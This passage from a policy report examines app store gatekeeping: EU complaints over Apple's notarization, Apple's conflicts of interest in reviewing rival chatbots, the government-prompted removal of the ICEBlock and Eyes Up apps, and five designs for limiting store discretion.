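The Commission hasn't sided with the groups on everything. When it opened an investigation into Apple's terms for outside apps in June 2024, it left notarization for a possible later inquiry. In April 2025 it fined Apple €500 million for limiting how developers could direct customers to offers outside the App Store, not for its checks on apps.

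### The complaints about notarization

Article 19 and GFF asked the Commission on October 22, 2025 to fine Apple and to investigate notarization. Reuters' *Apple hit with EU antitrust complaint over App Store policies* (2025) noted Apple's earlier defence that its rules hold marketplaces to minimum standards. The groups made four main arguments against notarization:

- Apple doesn't explain its criteria well enough, or say why they are necessary.
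- Mac owners can install unnotarized software, and large companies can install their own apps on staff iPhones, so Apple already manages without central approval.
- Apple encrypts each approved app, so outside experts can't confirm that it matches the developer's published code.
- One company that checks everything is a single point of failure.

Article 19 and GFF proposed that developers sign their own apps instead. In March 2026, they also took their case to the UK's competition regulator, which was consulting on commitments Apple had offered (Article 19 and GFF, 2026).

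The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), which campaigns for software that anyone can inspect and change, contributed to the complaint. FSFE's *Legal Corner* (2025) calls notarization "a mechanism of control disguised as a security feature". FSFE would replace it with many independent catalogues modelled on F-Droid, each with its own rules, and let users choose which ones to trust.

The groups have a good case that notarization gives Apple more control than security requires, as its trademark objections to the Macintosh emulator showed. Their complaint about secret criteria is less convincing, since Apple's guidelines mark which rules apply to notarization.

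Self-signing would also remove a human check that helps against fraud, and F-Droid's method of reading source code can miss what AI apps do. Anyone can read the code of an open-source photo app, but if the image model runs on a server, the code shows only that the app uploads a photo. About half the face-swap apps in the academic audit run their models on a server. Careful reviewers at a catalogue like F-Droid would still have to open the app and request a nude image, as Apple's would.

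### Reviewing a rival's chatbot

Apple and Google compete with some of the developers they review. Google makes the Gemini chatbot. Apple makes Siri, which it connected to OpenAI's ChatGPT in late 2024. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Gemini models would support a new Siri, so both companies have an interest in how well Gemini competes with chatbots such as Grok.

Elon Musk's companies xAI and X sued Apple and OpenAI in August 2025. They accused Apple of "deprioritizing" other chatbots' apps and of refusing to connect Grok to Siri, according to MacRumors' *Apple and OpenAI Must Face xAI Lawsuit Over Siri Integration* (2025). Apple and OpenAI replied that their deal to put ChatGPT in Siri wasn't exclusive. The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek reached the top of the App Store's free chart in January 2025, weeks after Apple added ChatGPT to Siri. This weakens the claim about the App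 Store, but it doesn't rule out bias against Grok in particular.

No court decided who was right. Judge Mark Pittman let the case proceed in November 2025 but warned that this wasn't a judgment on the merits, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Apple and OpenAI must face X Corp's lawsuit for now* (2025). MLex's *X Corp. suit against Apple over anticompetitive agreements set for Oct 2026* (2025) reported that the trial was due in the four weeks from October 19, 2026. On September 14, Musk's companies moved to drop their claims against Apple without giving a reason, as Claims Journal's *Musk's X Corp and SpaceXAI Resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple* (2026) reported. The settlement was confidential, and the court wouldn't let OpenAI see it, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*. The claims against OpenAI continued.

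The lawsuit overlapped with Apple's private warning to xAI over Grok's sexualized images. If Apple had removed Grok in January 2026, xAI could have cited the removal as new evidence that Apple suppresses rivals. A conflict of interest can therefore make a store too lenient as well as too strict. Outsiders can't tell whether this conflict affected Apple's decision.

European law doesn't yet deal with this conflict directly. Constantin (2026) explains in *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed* that the Digital Markets Act covers virtual assistants but that the Commission has never designated one. In March 2026, European broadcasters asked it to designate assistants including Siri. In April the Commission completed a review of the Act, found it "well-suited" to the rise of AI and saw no need to amend it.

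A safety rule can also burden a rival without naming it. In its 2024 antitrust suit, the US Justice Department accuses Apple of broadening its guidelines to stop apps from hosting mini programs, small apps that run inside another app. Chatbots that host other developers' tools create a similar conflict, since people could use them instead of buying apps in the store. Apple's rule that such hosts must filter content makes sense against nudify tools, but it also raises the cost of competing with the App Store.

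### The removal of ICEBlock

Apple had already quoted its guideline against "just plain creepy" content, which three senators cited against Grok, when it removed ICEBlock in October 2025. The app let users mark sightings of US immigration agents on a map and alerted others within five miles.

The app's developer, Joshua Aaron, is suing federal officials with help from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). The *Amended Complaint* (2026) gives his account of the events. Apple offered ICEBlock from about April 2025, after its lawyers and senior reviewers had vetted it. CNN reported on the app on June 30, and officials immediately said that it endangered agents and threatened to investigate Aaron. Apple left it in the store for another three months, during which it passed a million users.

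On October 2, Attorney General Pamela Bondi told Fox News, "We reached out to Apple today demanding they remove the ICEBlock app". Apple removed it that day. Apple said publicly that it had acted on information from law enforcement about safety risks. It told Aaron that ICEBlock broke guideline 1.1.1, which bars mean-spirited or discriminatory content, because people could use officers' locations to harm them.

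Apple and the officials had a real danger in mind, since a gunman had attacked an immigration detention facility in Dallas eight days earlier. The White House press secretary blamed ICEBlock and similar apps for such attacks, but Aaron's lawyers say nobody has produced evidence for this. They also point out that guideline 1.1.1 covers content "likely" to cause harm, which is a higher bar than content that people "can" use to cause harm. Apps that show the locations of other police, such as Waze and Apple Maps, stayed in the store.

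Aaron appealed immediately. Apple repeated its reason the next day and didn't disclose what law enforcement had told it. Google said that it had removed similar apps for breaking its policies and that ICEBlock had never been on Google Play. Aaron dropped plans for an Android version.

The removal was probably more effective than removing a nudify app would be. Aaron had no other ordinary way to get the app onto American iPhones, and live alerts about nearby places don't work as well on a website as a nudify tool does. The store therefore has the most power over apps that depend on the phone, whether or not they are harmful.

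### Challenges to government pressure

Eyes Up, an app that let people save and watch videos of immigration enforcement, also disappeared from the App Store in October 2025. Its developer and the organiser of a Facebook group sued. In April 2026, Judge Jorge Alonso found that the government had probably violated their right to free speech. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Government Likely Violated First Amendment* (2026) reproduces part of the decision.

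According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Case* page for that suit, the judge relied on the fact that officials had demanded the removals and hinted that Apple and Facebook could face prosecution. He issued an injunction in May and refused to dismiss the case in August. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* bars the officials from informal as well as formal action. But it binds only the government, so Apple can still keep the app out under its own rules.

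Aaron's case is moving more slowly. The government argues that Aaron can't trace the harm to officials because Apple may have had its own reasons to remove ICEBlock. The judge hadn't ruled on that argument by mid-November 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Case* page for the ICEBlock suit. Apple's wide discretion helps the government, because vaguer store rules make it easier to describe a removal under pressure as the store's own decision.

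Other governments use the stores far more often. Apple reported removing more than 1,700 apps in 2024 at the request of foreign governments, according to Aaron's lawyers. That total doesn't show how many were lawful political apps and how many were, for example, illegal gambling. Some individual cases are clearer:

- In 2019 Apple removed HKmap.live, which Hong Kong protesters used to follow police movements. Apple said people had used it to target and ambush officers, much the same reason it later gave for ICEBlock.
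- In 2021 Apple and Google removed an app from allies of the jailed Russian politician Alexei Navalny that recommended candidates. Russian officials had reportedly threatened to prosecute the companies' local staff.
- In 2023 Apple removed many chatbot apps from its Chinese store shortly before new rules on generative AI took effect, and told developers that they lacked the required permits.

Apple usually says it must obey the law wherever it operates, even when it disagrees. That is a fair answer to a valid legal order, since refusing may mean leaving the country. It doesn't explain the removal of ICEBlock, for which Apple cited its own guideline.

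### Ways to limit the power

The safety argument supports some screening of apps, but stores don't need unlimited discretion to do it. Five designs would limit that discretion.

A legislature could write a narrow list of harms that justify keeping an app off phones altogether, such as malware, fraud and tools for making non-consensual intimate images. Apple could still keep other apps out of its own store, but it couldn't stop people from getting them elsewhere. The EU has tried part of this, though its exceptions don't mention fake nudes. The main drawback is that new kinds of harm appear faster than legislatures act. Governments can also write bad lists. China's permit rules for chatbots are law too, so this approach protects speech only where courts can strike down a rule.

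An independent body couldn't review every app submission, but it could hear developers' appeals against the stores' decisions. Judge Donato's order against Google provided for a three-member technical committee to hear disputes. Epic and Google would each choose one member, and those two would choose the third. The EU's Digital Services Act lets developers take a removal to a certified outside body, though its decision doesn't bind the store. If developers contested 1% of the 2 million submissions that Apple rejected in 2025, an appeals body would get 20,000 cases a year, or about 80 each working day, and it would need funding. Being independent also doesn't make a body better at detecting harmful apps. The outside body behind Google Play's age ratings has rated nudify apps as suitable for children.

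One option is to hold the store owner's apps to the same rules as everyone else's. The Digital Markets Act already forbids Apple and Google from ranking their own products more favourably, and the UK regulator has sought commitments on fair review and ranking. For AI apps, a store could put its owner's image tools through the same tests as everyone else's and publish both sets of results, which would cost little. But the same rules can still burden competitors more, since a commission that Apple charges itself costs Apple nothing. Equal rules also wouldn't protect an app like ICEBlock, which didn't compete with the store owner's products.

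The Digital Services Act already requires stores to give developers reasons for their decisions and a way to appeal, but these can achieve little on their own, as the ICEBlock case shows. Apple gave the app's developer, Aaron, a reason and a quick reply to his appeal, but it made both decisions itself and did not share its evidence. Detailed reasons can also help dishonest developers, such as the operators of the fake dating apps, who redesigned their code to defeat the stores' checks. A store could avoid that by showing the evidence to an outside reviewer instead of the developer. It could also disclose every removal that followed contact from an official, even if it removed the app under its own rules.

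The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit each year and to give approved researchers access to some data. Outside auditors could run the sample tests of image apps that Daffalla, Chao and Zeng want the stores to run. They could also examine rejected apps to find out how often reviewers turn away harmless ones. The testing would cost little, but the auditors would need legal protection for any illegal images they produced and would have to keep developers' secrets.

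The table gives a judgment of how each design would affect three problems.

| Design | Nudify apps | Favouring the store's own products | Removals like ICEBlock's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow harm rules | helps if the law names them | helps, since rivals can go elsewhere | helps where courts are independent |
| Independent review | little effect on detection | helps on appeal | helps if its decisions are binding |
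| Equal rules | no effect on other developers' apps | helps most | no effect |
| Reasons and appeals | little effect | some help | little help without the evidence |
| Outside auditors | helps most | some help | shows a pattern, but only afterwards |

Auditors and narrow harm rules work well together because auditors would push the stores to find nudify apps, while the rules would limit what else the stores could block. Lawmakers would still face a hard choice about whether to let people install apps from outside the stores. A right to do so would have kept ICEBlock available while Aaron contested its removal, but it would also help the developer of a nudify app that Apple had rejected, unless the law already excluded such apps.
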